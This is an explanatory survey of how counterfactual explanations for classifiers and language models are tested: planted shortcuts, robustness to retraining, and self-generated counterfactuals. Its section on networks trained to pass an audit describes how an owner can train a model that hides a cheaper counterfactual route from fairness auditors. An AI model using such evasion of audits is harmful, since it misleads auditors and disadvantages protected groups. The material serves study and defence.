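The helper had an even larger effect on the explanations of a trained network, AlexNet. Other classifiers recognised the target class in 32% to 43% of AlexNet's counterfactuals with the helper, but in only 3% to 10% without it. Most of what made these images look like leopards to other classifiers therefore came from the helper. AlexNet's flip rate barely reflected this, since its own output changed to the target in 99% of cases with the helper and 98% without it.

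Väth and colleagues recommend discarding images that don't change the explained classifier's output. This filter would remove every image made for RandomNet but keep nearly all of those made for AlexNet, along with whatever the helper added to them. The researchers compared averages over groups of images and randomised the whole network at once, so their results don't show which layers the counterfactuals depend on.

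*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also describes a test in which the explanation's meaning should not change. The tester shifts all the inputs and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel the shift. For example, the bank could record every debt as 10 thousand higher than it is and have the network subtract 10 thousand first. The explanation "debt 30" should then become "debt 40", which describes the same customer.

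### Swapping in a network with a known rule

A random network has no sensible rule, so nobody can say what its counterfactuals should be. A tester can avoid this problem by replacing the network with one whose rule is known. Suppose the new network approves everyone with an income of at least 50 and ignores debt. The right answer for the refused applicant is now "income 50". If the generator still returns "debt 30", that answer reflects the generator rather than the network. A generator that tests its answers before returning them may return nothing. This avoids a false explanation but shows that the generator can't find a change in income.

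The new rule has to change the correct answer. A network that approves whenever $d \ge 10$, with no approvals for people in debt, would leave "debt 30" correct, so an unchanged answer would prove nothing. The tester should compare the new answer with what the new rule requires, rather than only check that it changed, because a generator that picks debts at random would also give a new answer after every swap.

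*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) reports a related experiment, in which the rules were not known in advance, on several linear classifiers trained on the output of one fixed, pretrained encoder. The success of the counterfactual search varied far more between classifiers than their accuracy did. The paper treats this as a weakness of counterfactuals as auditing tools, but it could equally be a sign that they work. Classifiers with similar accuracy can have different decision boundaries, and if a generator gave the same results for all of them, those results would reflect the shared encoder rather than the individual classifiers.

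### Planting a shortcut

With images, the easiest way to give a network a known rule is to plant a shortcut, a feature that accompanies one class in the training data but has nothing to do with it. The test has four steps:

1. Add a mark, such as a watermark, to most training images of one class, and train the network.
2. Add the mark to new images and remove it from others by hand, to confirm that the network's output depends on it.
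3. Generate counterfactuals and count how many add or remove the mark.
4. Repeat the count for a control network, trained on images in which the mark is equally common in both classes.

The control matters because a generative model trained on the watermarked images may have learned to associate the watermark with one class. It could then add watermarks to its counterfactuals even for a network that doesn't use them.

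In their 2025 study, Bender and colleagues planted two shortcuts besides the copyright tag on smiling faces. In artificial images of a square, the right answer depended on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness was correlated with it, and the network learned to use the background. In tissue images, all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. The "dominant rate" is how often the counterfactuals change the network's main feature, divided by how often that feature actually dominates, so 100% means the two frequencies match. The table also gives the share of the network's error that retraining with the counterfactuals removed.

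| Method | Squares, dominant rate | Squares, error removed | Hospitals, dominant rate | Hospitals, error removed | Tagged faces, error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 36.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 0.0% | 9.3% | 2.1% | −3.8% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 7.4% | −3.3% | 64.5% | 16.3% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 103.9% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 22.0% | 69.6% |

DiME changed the network's output for about a third of the square images, but its dominant rate was zero, so these valid counterfactuals would not have shown an engineer that the network relies on the background. All four methods use the same type of diffusion model, so the differences come mainly from how they search. SCE's rate of 103.9% means it changed the background slightly more often than the network's reliance on it would justify. The comparison has no control network that ignores the background, so it can't rule out that SCE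 tends to alter large areas whatever the network does.

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, chose the change to the image in advance and measured the network's response. Their generator, FastDiME, adds or removes a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray, guided by a separate classifier that recognises the shortcut. They ran the network being tested on both versions of the image. To check the method, they trained networks on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut carried no information about the label. The table gives the average absolute change in predicted probability between the two versions.

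| Label and shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grows with the strength of the shortcut, but it doesn't fall to zero when the shortcut is useless. The signed averages help explain why. Removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by an average of 0.40 for the network trained at 100% and 0.14 for the one at 75%, but raised it by 0.01 at 50%. The absolute change of 0.12 at 50% therefore consists of rises and falls that nearly cancel out, as we would expect if the editing disturbed the images in ways unrelated to pacemakers. The result for smiles is less clear, since removing one still shifted the age prediction by 0.09 at 50%. The generator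 may have altered signs of age along with the smile.

Weng and colleagues warn that a generator may change signs of the disease together with the shortcut. For the medical images, they used only diseased patients to train the classifier that guides the generator, so the classifier couldn't learn to associate pacemakers with disease. Their edits don't depend on the network being tested, and don't need to, because the evidence is how the network responds to them.

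Counterfactuals have also helped repair networks with planted shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares several ways of correcting such networks when data are scarce. Adding counterfactuals to the training data improved performance most consistently. This is indirect evidence that the counterfactuals exposed real shortcuts, though Bender helped develop that method.

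### Tying the edit to the classifier, or leaving the classifier out

Some recent methods try to remove the generator's influence entirely. Kelly and colleagues build counterfactuals for medical scans without a generative model. For a scan that the classifier calls healthy, they find the most similar scan that it calls diseased. They have already identified a small set of pixels in that second scan that is enough for the classifier to call it diseased when everything else is masked. They place a small rectangle over the same position on the first scan and shift the values inside it step by step towards those in the second. If the classifier's output doesn't change, they try a larger rectangle.

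The result shows how small a local change can alter the classifier's output, even if the change doesn't resemble any real disease. But the position and pixel values come from another patient's scan, and the user chooses the rectangle, so the result does not depend on the classifier alone. The method can also smooth the rectangle's edges after the classifier's last run, so a tester should run the classifier once more on the finished image.

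Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, start from the classifier's internal features $z$, the numbers from which its last layer computes the logits. In that space the boundary between two classes is flat, and their method, Mirror-CFE, treats it as a mirror. If the difference between the two logits is $w^\top z + b$, the features move to

$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w^\top z + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

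At $k = 0.5$ the features reach the boundary, and at $k = 1$ they reach the mirror image of the starting point. A trained decoder then turns $z_k$ into a picture. Because the classifier determines only where the features go and the decoder determines what the picture looks like, this method could also benefit from the weight test.

Chowdhury and colleagues checked for adversarial examples by blurring each counterfactual and running the classifier again. The classifier still assigned the target class to 99% of the earliest counterfactuals past the boundary. But of the examples they printed, they judged two of the three clothing images and the one blood cell to be adversarial. A counterfactual can evidently keep its target class after blurring without showing a viewer anything meaningful.

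*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator on the classifier's outputs, then uses it to move an image past the classifier's boundary towards the true boundary between the classes. Suppose the bank's applicants repay their loans only when $d$ is at least 15. The counterfactual would then be "debt 25", although the network would already approve "debt 30". "Debt 25" is a better example of a customer who repays, and more useful as training data, but 5 of the 11 thousand that the applicant would have to repay are not needed for the network's approval.

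*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) leaves out the classifier because guidance from a classifier can pull the edits towards the classifier's biases. It trains a model to split each image into a part that two groups of images share and a part specific to one group. To add a tumour to a healthy brain scan, the method keeps the scan's shared part and takes the specific part from a scan with a tumour.

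A classifier that had played no role in making the edited scans changed its output to the intended class for 95.3% of the scans with an added tumour and 91.4% of those with a tumour removed. The corresponding rates for ACE, which follows the classifier's gradients, were 97.7% and 89.5%. A high flip rate is therefore not evidence that a counterfactual depends on the network it is supposed to explain.

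The edits of He and Gori can explain only how the two groups of scans differ. If one hospital's scanner had left a mark on every scan with a tumour, their method would probably transfer the mark along with the tumour, whether or not the classifier used the mark. The edits can still help to test a classifier if someone examines the cases where its output doesn't change. The classifier still labelled 4.7% of the healthy scans as healthy after the edit, either because the generator failed to add a convincing tumour or because the classifier failed to detect one.

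## Does the explanation survive small changes to the input or the network?

Suppose the refused applicant follows the bank's letter, repays 6 thousand and applies again with a debt of 30. Meanwhile the bank has retrained its network, and the constant at the end of the score has moved from −10 to −12. His score is now 10 + 0 − 12 = −2, so the bank refuses him again. If the letter had given a target debt of 28 and he had met it, his score would be 0 and he would get the loan.

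The explanation "Debt 30" was still true of the network the bank was using when it wrote the letter. A tester can change the input slightly, rerun the generator with another random seed, or retrain the network. If the explanation then changes or stops working, the cause may be the search, the network or the explanation itself, depending on what the tester changed.

### A slightly different applicant

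For the applicant with a debt of 36, an exact solver finds that the smallest change is to "debt 41". His neighbour also earns 40 but owes 35, so her $d$ is 5, and the solver's answer for her is "debt 30". Their debts differ by only 1 thousand, yet the solver's answer is for him to borrow 5 thousand and for her to repay 5 thousand. Both answers are correct. The jump comes from the network, which approves two separate groups, and the nearer group changes at $d = 4.5$, halfway between them.

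If two inputs are a distance $\epsilon$ apart, and the target and permitted changes are the same for both, the distances to their nearest counterfactuals differ by at most $\epsilon$. This is because any counterfactual for one input is at most $\epsilon$ farther from the other. Suppose a tester moves the input by $\epsilon$ and the distance to the generator's counterfactual falls by more than $\epsilon$. Then the search missed a closer counterfactual for the original input, and any explanation that presented the original result as the smallest change was wrong.

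No method can avoid jumps on every network, as Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved. They treat an explanation as an arrow from the original input, which for a counterfactual $x'$ is $x' - x$. They require two things of it:

- Whenever a person can reach a satisfactory outcome by moving at most a distance $r$, the arrow points towards an input that achieves it. The arrow's length doesn't matter.
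- The arrow changes continuously as the input changes.

For every $r$ above zero, there is a continuous function $f$ for which no method meets both requirements. The theorem assumes that a person's satisfaction depends only on the outputs before and after the change, and that some change in output would satisfy a person who isn't already satisfied. It also assumes that the input space contains a straight segment longer than $r$ along which people may move freely.

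The proof idea applies to the loan network. Suppose applicants can change only their debt, by at most 6 thousand. Refused applicants with $d$ below 4 can get approved only by borrowing, and those with $d$ above 5 only by repaying. Between 4 and 5, either works. The arrow therefore has to reverse somewhere between 4 and 5, and a continuous arrow must pass through zero to reverse. An applicant at that point gets no direction, despite having two ways to get approved. If the limit were 5 thousand, applicants strictly between 4 and 5 would have no way to get approved, so the arrow could pass through zero there and still give a direction to everyone who could get approved.

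Some networks avoid these jumps. Fokkema and colleagues show that the nearest counterfactual moves continuously if the approved inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. A rule that approved only applicants with $d \ge 10$ would meet this condition, but few neural networks do. Jumps occur only where two nearest counterfactuals tie. Exact ties are rare, though many people may be close to one. One remedy is to report every option, so that both neighbours would read "debt 41 or debt 30".

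### The same applicant with another seed

If the input and the network stay the same, any change in the explanation must come from the generator. When $\lambda$ is large, Wachter's search on the loan network ends near $d = 10$ from any starting point with $d$ above 1, and near $d = -1$ from any starting point below 1. Different seeds can therefore return "debt 30" and "debt 41". Both are valid, but their distances from the applicant differ, so at most one can be minimal.

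Runs can disagree for legitimate reasons, because two answers may be equally close and some generators, such as DiCE, are designed to return several different counterfactuals. Agreement between runs is also weak evidence. For example, if every seed starts the search within 2 thousand of the applicant's own $d$ of 4, every run returns "debt 30" and misses the closer answer.

### Networks trained to pass an audit

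A dishonest network owner can exploit searches that get stuck. Auditors sometimes check fairness by comparing how large a change each of two groups needs to get a better decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained networks that pass this check, but the search finds a much smaller change for one group if the owner first adds a small fixed perturbation $p$ to that group's inputs. In their example, changing a man's age by half a year leads the search to a much easier way to get a loan.

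Training has two stages. The first chooses $p$ and the weights together, so that the network is accurate, $p$ is small, and refused members of the favoured group come close to approval once $p$ is added. The second fixes $p$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{N}\bigl[\mathrm{dist}(x, A(x+p))\bigr] + \Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{P}\bigl[\mathrm{dist}(x, A(x))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{N}\bigl[\mathrm{dist}(x, A(x))\bigr]\Bigr)^2.$$

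Here $A(x)$ is the counterfactual that the search finds from $x$, $P$ is the refused part of the protected group and $N$ is the refused part of the favoured group. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second makes the secret route short, and the third makes the two groups look alike to an auditor who starts the search from the unaltered inputs. A constraint keeps the secret route shorter than the protected group's average.

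The table shows the average distance between an input and its counterfactual. The networks predict violent crime in American communities, and majority-black communities are the protected group. Each row uses a separate network, trained against that row's search method.

| Search method | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group with $p$ | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1× |
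| Sparse Wachter | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3× |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6× |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5× |

The network trained against Wachter's search was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary network. On German credit data, Slack and colleagues report that cost fell by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2, although the costs they list give a range of 1.6 to 3.0.

All distances are measured from the original input, so the last two cost columns can be compared directly. For the favoured group, counterfactuals existed at an average distance of 1.76, but the auditor saw ones at an average of 35.31. If all of these counterfactuals were valid, the auditor's had an average excess distance of at least 33.55. A plausibility check would not have caught this, because the counterfactuals found with $p$ were more realistic than those found without it.

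An exact solver can't get stuck this way, but these networks have four layers of 200 tanh units, which the ReLU encoding described earlier doesn't cover. In practice, an auditor would start the search from many points, keep the closest valid answer for each person and then compare the groups. Slack and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the starting point for Wachter's search. The cost reduction was 16.9 times when the search started from the average of the inputs with the desired output, 4.3 times from random points and 1.2 times from the original input plus random noise.

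The network's accuracy also fell to 75.3% with the noisy start. Since accuracy differed between the rules, Slack and colleagues seem to have trained a new network against each one. If so, the noisy start looks like a strong defence, because it worked even against a network trained to withstand it. The result doesn't show how often repeated searches would expose a network trained against the usual start. Letting the search change fewer features and using a smaller network also weakened the manipulation, but a network with a quarter of the parameters was only 72% accurate.

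### Allowing every weight to move

A tester can check whether a counterfactual would survive retraining by testing whether it still holds when every weight changes slightly. *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) does this with an interval network, which replaces each weight $w$ with the range $[w - \delta, w + \delta]$, does the same for each bias, and calculates the range of possible outputs. A counterfactual is Δ-robust if every network within these ranges gives it the promised output. The paper also checks that the original input keeps its old output in all of these networks, since otherwise the person might not need to change anything.

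Let every weight and constant in the loan network move by up to 0.01. For "debt 30", the first ReLU receives

$$[0.99, 1.01] \times 40 + [-1.01, -0.99] \times 30 + [-0.01, 0.01] = [9.29, 10.71],$$

and the second stays off. The lowest possible score is $0.99 \times 9.29 - 10.01 = -0.81$ and the highest is $1.01 \times 10.71 - 9.99 = 0.83$, so "debt 30" is not Δ-robust. For "debt 28" the lowest score is 1.19, so it passes. "Debt 41" does worst, with scores from −4.12 to 4.14, because the second ReLU's output is multiplied by about 5.

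In larger networks, a mixed-integer solver finds the lowest score. Jiang and colleagues tested three ordinary generators on four datasets, with $\delta$ up to the largest value for which at least 50 test inputs kept their original output. Even at a tenth of that value, none of the counterfactuals were Δ-robust.

They also retrained the networks on the original data plus new data and checked which counterfactuals were still valid. The table compares the exact solver of Mohammadi and colleagues with a version that searches farther from the input until it finds a Δ-robust counterfactual. Every counterfactual from both versions was valid before retraining.

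| Dataset | Exact solver, valid after retraining | Average distance | Robust version, valid after retraining | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0% | 0.049 | 100% | 0.212 |
| no2 | 32% | 0.032 | 100% | 0.059 |
| Small business loans | 4% | 0.007 | 100% | 0.018 |
| Credit | 74% | 0.024 | 100% | 0.031 |

A counterfactual fails the interval test if any network within the ranges would break it, so one that fails may still survive retraining. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, compare two ways of choosing $\delta$. One measures how far the weights move when the network trains further on 10% of the new data. The other raises $\delta$ until all the counterfactuals for a validation set survive in ten retrained networks. The second method gave much smaller values, about as large as the weight changes from training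 on 2% of the new data. Passing the interval test is therefore much harder than surviving a typical retraining.

The distance between two networks' weights is also a poor guide to how differently they behave. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks with Probabilistic Guarantees* points out that a network's weights can change greatly with little or no change in its predictions. In the loan network, doubling the weights into the first ReLU and halving the weight out of it moves some weights by 1 but changes no decision. If we widened the ranges to $\delta = 1$ to include this change, no counterfactual would pass for any applicant.

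### Retraining many times

A tester can avoid measuring weights by retraining the network and counting how often the counterfactual still works. BetaRCE, from Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change*, turns this count into a guarantee:

1. Decide which changes to allow, such as a new training seed, resampled data or a different number of layers.
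2. Train $k$ networks with changes drawn at random from those allowed.
3. Count the networks that give the counterfactual the promised output, say $m$ of them.
4. Represent the unknown survival rate by a Beta distribution with parameters $m + 0.5$ and $k - m + 0.5$, and accept the counterfactual if the rate exceeds the target with the required confidence.

With 32 networks, a 90% target and 95% confidence, all 32 have to agree. The lower bound on the survival rate is then about 94%, and a single disagreement reduces it to about 88%. The same networks can check every counterfactual, so the tester trains them only once. If a counterfactual fails, BetaRCE searches around it for a nearby one that passes.

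Stępka and colleagues found that counterfactuals from three standard generators survived a change of training seed 72% to 92% of the time on two datasets. BetaRCE, with a 90% target, reached 90.2% on both. When the researchers resampled the training data for credit applicants, BetaRCE fell slightly short at 88.0%, even though its counterfactuals were on average 62% farther from the original input than the counterfactuals it started from. Its guarantee covers only the kinds of change chosen in the first step.

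Counterfactuals for random forests can be even less stable. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022), in *Don't Explain Noise*, used an exact solver to find the nearest counterfactuals for forests of 100 trees, then trained new forests on the same data. The share of counterfactuals that remained valid for the new forests ranged from 17% to 92% across eight datasets, and was below half on five of them.

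The way a forest votes explains much of this. The nearest counterfactual usually lies where just over half the trees vote for the new class. If a newly trained tree also has a 50% chance of voting for that class, a new forest will predict it only about half the time. The search probably lowers this rate further by favouring points where the current trees happen to vote for the new class more often than newly trained trees would.

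Adding trees doesn't solve the problem, because the search still stops at half the votes. Forel and colleagues instead require a larger majority. For a 90% survival rate with 100 trees, the basic version of their method needs about 57% of the votes. They tested only forests, but their argument also covers ensembles of neural networks trained independently from random starting weights.

Even without retraining, a bank may have several equally accurate networks to choose from. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, show that the size of the change needed to satisfy two networks at once depends on how differently they score the people they refuse, not directly on their overall error rates. They found that counterfactuals close to real data transferred better between networks than those closest to the original input, but required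 larger changes. Forel and colleagues found that closeness to real data did little to keep counterfactuals valid across random forests, so it can't replace a direct test on other networks.

### Good advice and true explanations

An unstable explanation may be accurate because the network itself is unstable. Suppose the loan network also approved applicants with $d$ between 7.9 and 8.1, through an accident of training. "Debt 32" would then be valid, and it would be closer to the refused applicant than "debt 41" or "debt 30". A slightly different debt would lead to a refusal, and retraining would probably remove that range of approvals, but "debt 32" would still describe the present network correctly.

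The exact solver's results show the same conflict in real data. Its counterfactuals for the diabetes dataset were all valid and, apart from rounding errors, the closest possible, but none of them worked after the network was retrained. The robust version's counterfactuals all remained valid, but across the four datasets they were on average 1.3 to 4.3 times as far from the original input, so it would have been false to call them the smallest changes.

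Passing a robustness test isn't evidence of faithfulness either. A generator that never runs the network gives the same counterfactuals no matter how often the bank retrains the network, and "debt 0" would stay valid after almost any retraining.

Forel and colleagues disagree, arguing that a counterfactual that fails after retraining on the same data is "only noise" and doesn't explain anything. This is reasonable if the question is what training reliably learns from the data. But the bank makes its decisions with one particular network, and if noise in training led that network to refuse an applicant, a faithful explanation has to reflect the noise. Retraining can help identify such accidents, as in the earlier test for adversarial examples, but it can't show that the original explanation was false.

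Advice is different because it makes a claim about the future. Pawelczyk and colleagues distinguish using counterfactuals to understand a network's decision boundary from using them to recommend changes, and study only the second use. An applicant who spends a year repaying his debt needs an answer that will still work when he returns. The bank could tell him "debt 28" and explain that this includes a margin for future changes, or it could tell him "debt 30" and promise to judge his next application by the present network, which would spare him from repaying the extra 2 thousand.

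## Can a language model say what would change its own answer?

Suppose the bank replaces its loan network with a language model that makes the same decisions. The refused applicant, who earns 40 and owes 36, can ask the model what would have changed its answer. It might reply "debt 20", which would have led it to approve the loan but is a far larger change than necessary, or "debt 32", at which it would still have refused. Language models make both mistakes, and which one they make depends largely on how the question is worded.

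When a language model says what would change its own answer, its reply is a self-generated counterfactual. Getting one takes one more prompt and no access to the model's weights, but someone has to check it.

### Why the check needs a fresh window

The check has four steps:

1. Give the model the input and record its answer.
2. Ask it to edit the input so that its answer would be a stated alternative.
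3. Open a new context window (the text a language model can see while it writes) with none of the earlier conversation in it, and give the model the edited input with the prompt from step 1.
4. Compare the new answer with the promised one.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran this check on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, someone fills a box with jelly beans until it weighs 2 pounds, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the weight with gummy worms. A Llama model correctly answered 16. When they asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first weight to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22. In a new conversation, it answered the revised problem with 26.

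This counterfactual is invalid because the model didn't answer 25. It would have been valid if the model had reached 25 by mistake. (A first weight of 3.5 pounds would have made 25 correct.)

The researchers also repeated step 3 with the earlier conversation still visible. The table gives the validity of the edits first in a fresh window, then with the earlier conversation visible. In the income task, the model predicts whether a person described in census data earns over $50,000. In the decision task, it decides hypothetical cases, such as whether to grant someone a loan.

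| Model | Maths | Income | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 13% / 61% | 67% / 99% | 90% / 77% |
| Mistral 24B | 0% / 86% | 53% / 99% | 84% / 90% |
| Gemma 27B | 6% / 85% | 100% / 100% | 84% / 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3% / 54% | 34% / 50% | 84% / 66% |

Across all seven models, average validity on the maths problems was 5% in a fresh window and 54% with the earlier turns visible, probably because the target number appears in the conversation and the model can repeat it instead of solving the problem. On the decision task, the earlier turns lowered validity for three of the four models, perhaps because the models tended to stick to their first answer. On both tasks, the result depends on the conversation as well as the edited input. When an applicant follows the model's advice and applies again, the model will judge the new application without that conversation, so only the fresh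 window shows what will happen.

### Tables small enough to try every row

The fresh window shows whether an edit works, but not whether a smaller one would have worked too. Mayne and colleagues made this measurable by using three artificial tables that contain every combination of a few features:

- **Income:** age and education, 1,920 rows. Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year?
- **House prices:** floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 1,600 rows. Does this house cost more than $1.5 million?
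- **Heart disease:** age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, 1,936 rows. Does this patient have heart disease?

They first collected each model's answer to every row, which gave them its complete decision boundary. Every edit a model could propose is another row of the table, so they could look up the answer the model had given it in a separate window. They could also find the nearest row with the other answer and use it to calculate the excess distance of any valid edit. They used Gower distance, which is 1 between opposite extremes of the table.

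The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each received two prompts for every row, in separate conversations. In one, the model was asked to revise the data so that its answer would change. In the other, it was asked for the smallest such change, told how to compute Gower distance, and told that the revision should fall just across its "internal decision boundary". The table shows averages over the seven models.

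| Dataset and prompt | Valid edits | Excess distance of valid edits | Exactly minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, any change | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income, smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices, any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices, smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease, any change | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease, smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

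When free to make any change, the models nearly always succeeded, but they changed much more than they needed to. For comparison, "debt 20" has an excess distance of about 0.15 on this scale, if incomes span 200 thousand and debts 50 thousand. When o3 had to make a house cost more than $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the table in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. We can learn almost nothing about o3's boundary from that answer, because it would be valid for nearly any sensible boundary.

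When the models had to find the smallest change that would alter their answer, most of their edits were too small to alter it. They found an exactly minimal counterfactual in 14.9% of cases on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

The small excess distances under this prompt are less impressive than they look, because they cover only the valid edits. Mayne and colleagues point out that a small edit succeeds when the original row lies close to the boundary. Their averages fit this explanation, since between half and two-thirds of the valid edits were exactly minimal. A model that always made the smallest edit the table allows would produce a similar pattern, usually failing but giving an exactly minimal edit whenever the boundary was one step away.

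The trade-off persisted when Mayne and colleagues let the models choose their words partly at random. In further checks on Llama 3.3 70B, it also persisted under three other distance measures and twenty rewordings of each prompt.

### Why the models miss

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the edits fail because the models have no stable boundary to find. They wrote 50 versions of the income question and ran Llama 3.3 70B on each. Its answers varied with the wording only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid edits remained invalid under all 50 versions, so most of the failures were not near misses.

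Another possible explanation is that the models can't compute the distance. To check, Mayne and colleagues gave them a house and four alternatives, and asked which alternative was closest by Gower distance. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Gemma 2, Llama 3.3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 were right 58% to 72% of the time, so arithmetic may be part of the problem for them. But o3 was right every time, yet only 40% of its minimal edits to houses were valid. The larger DeepSeek model was right in 99.8% of trials, but only 10% of its minimal edits to the income data were valid.

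Models seem to lack self-prediction. To find a small edit that changes its answer, a model has to estimate how it would answer the edited question. Mayne and colleagues read 30 traces of the reasoning that the larger DeepSeek model writes out before it answers. The model calculated distances correctly but never explicitly tried to predict how it would classify a candidate. It often wrote as if the boundary belonged to another model that it couldn't examine.

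They then told the model to propose at least five candidates, imagine seeing each one in a new window, predict its own answer, and choose the closest candidate that it expected to work. The model followed these instructions, but validity on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the average excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. Many of its self-predictions seemed wrong. Reasoning traces may not reflect everything a model computes, so the 30 traces are weak evidence on their own. The small improvement under these instructions is stronger evidence, because the model did little better even when it tried to predict its own answers.

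Mayne and colleagues suggest that this is unsurprising because ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate context window.

### What is known about newer models

These seven models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the full enumeration on models from 2026. The closest test is a benchmark in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026). In one of its tasks, a model proposes a minimal edit to a prompt that should change its own response, then responds to the edited prompt. Three small open models succeeded 49% to 57% of the time. Zeng and colleagues didn't measure excess distance, so we can't tell from these rates whether the trade-off has eased. The task is also easier than aiming for a particular answer. For example, changing almost any number in a maths problem will change the answer, but few changes will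 make the answer 25.

The benchmark covers 18 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and one of its examples shows that strong models can mispredict their own answers. In the question, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. The correct answer, their combined weight, is 623 pounds. Zeng and colleagues added a note that Alex's recorded weight in "this dataset" is 497 pounds, one less than the correct figure. All three models predicted that they would ignore the note. It changed Opus 4.7's answer in only 3 of 10 runs, but GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10. This single example was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

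The effects of the smallest edits may also be the hardest for a model to predict. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request. Their ability to distinguish requests they would refuse from those they would answer fell by 40% to 75% near the boundary between the two, where their behaviour varied. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably predict a response that is partly random. But a minimal counterfactual has to lie near the boundary, so a model that predicts itself well on clear cases could still fail to find one.

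### Editing film reviews

The results look much better for ordinary text. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models, four from the Llama 3 family and six from Qwen 2.5, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether a film review was positive or whether one statement followed from another. They then made a minimal edit intended to reverse their answer and classified the edited text.

Larger models did far better. In the Llama family, the flip rate on film reviews rose from 4% for the smallest model to 89% for the largest, and in the Qwen family from 12% to 87%. Across all the settings, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, and the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

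That average does not show that the rate nearly levelled off on film reviews. With the basic prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model flipped its answer on 80% of reviews and the 70-billion-parameter one on 82%, although the gap was wider on the other task (65% and 87%). The smallest models' very low rates may reflect poor classification as much as poor explanation, because a model that calls nearly every review positive will seldom change its answer, however good the edit.

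Kalyvas and colleagues also measured whether the models edited the words that people consider important. Human annotators had marked the passages that supported the correct answer. If $TP$ is the number of edits inside those passages and $FP$ the number outside them, the measure is

$$\mathrm{ESMP} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}.$$

Evidence-Supported Modification Precision (ESMP) is the fraction of the words a model changes that lie in marked passages. A model that changes five words, three of them in marked passages, scores 0.6. This score also rose with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

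They compared three ways of asking for the edit. The basic prompt gives the model the text and its label. The chat-history version asks for the edit in the same conversation where the model made its prediction. The rationale-guided version first asks the model to list the words that caused its prediction, then lets it change only those words. The table averages the results over all ten models and both tasks. Closeness is 1 minus the share of the text that changed.

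| Prompt | Flip rate | Closeness | ESMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chat history | 65% | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Rationale-guided | 63% | 0.80 | 0.46 |

The rationale-guided edits look best to a human reader because they are shorter and closer to the evidence that people marked. But they flipped the model's answer slightly less often than the chat-history edits. For the three largest Qwen models, they also flipped it less often than the basic prompt's edits on both tasks. On film reviews, the largest model's flip rate was 94% with the basic prompt and 83% with the rationale-guided one. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the listed words may reflect the structure of the prompt rather than what drives the model's decision.

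Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tried a similar prompt, with mixed results. Average validity over their seven models and six datasets fell from 59% to 53%. For Llama 70B on the decision task, it fell from 90% to 47%.

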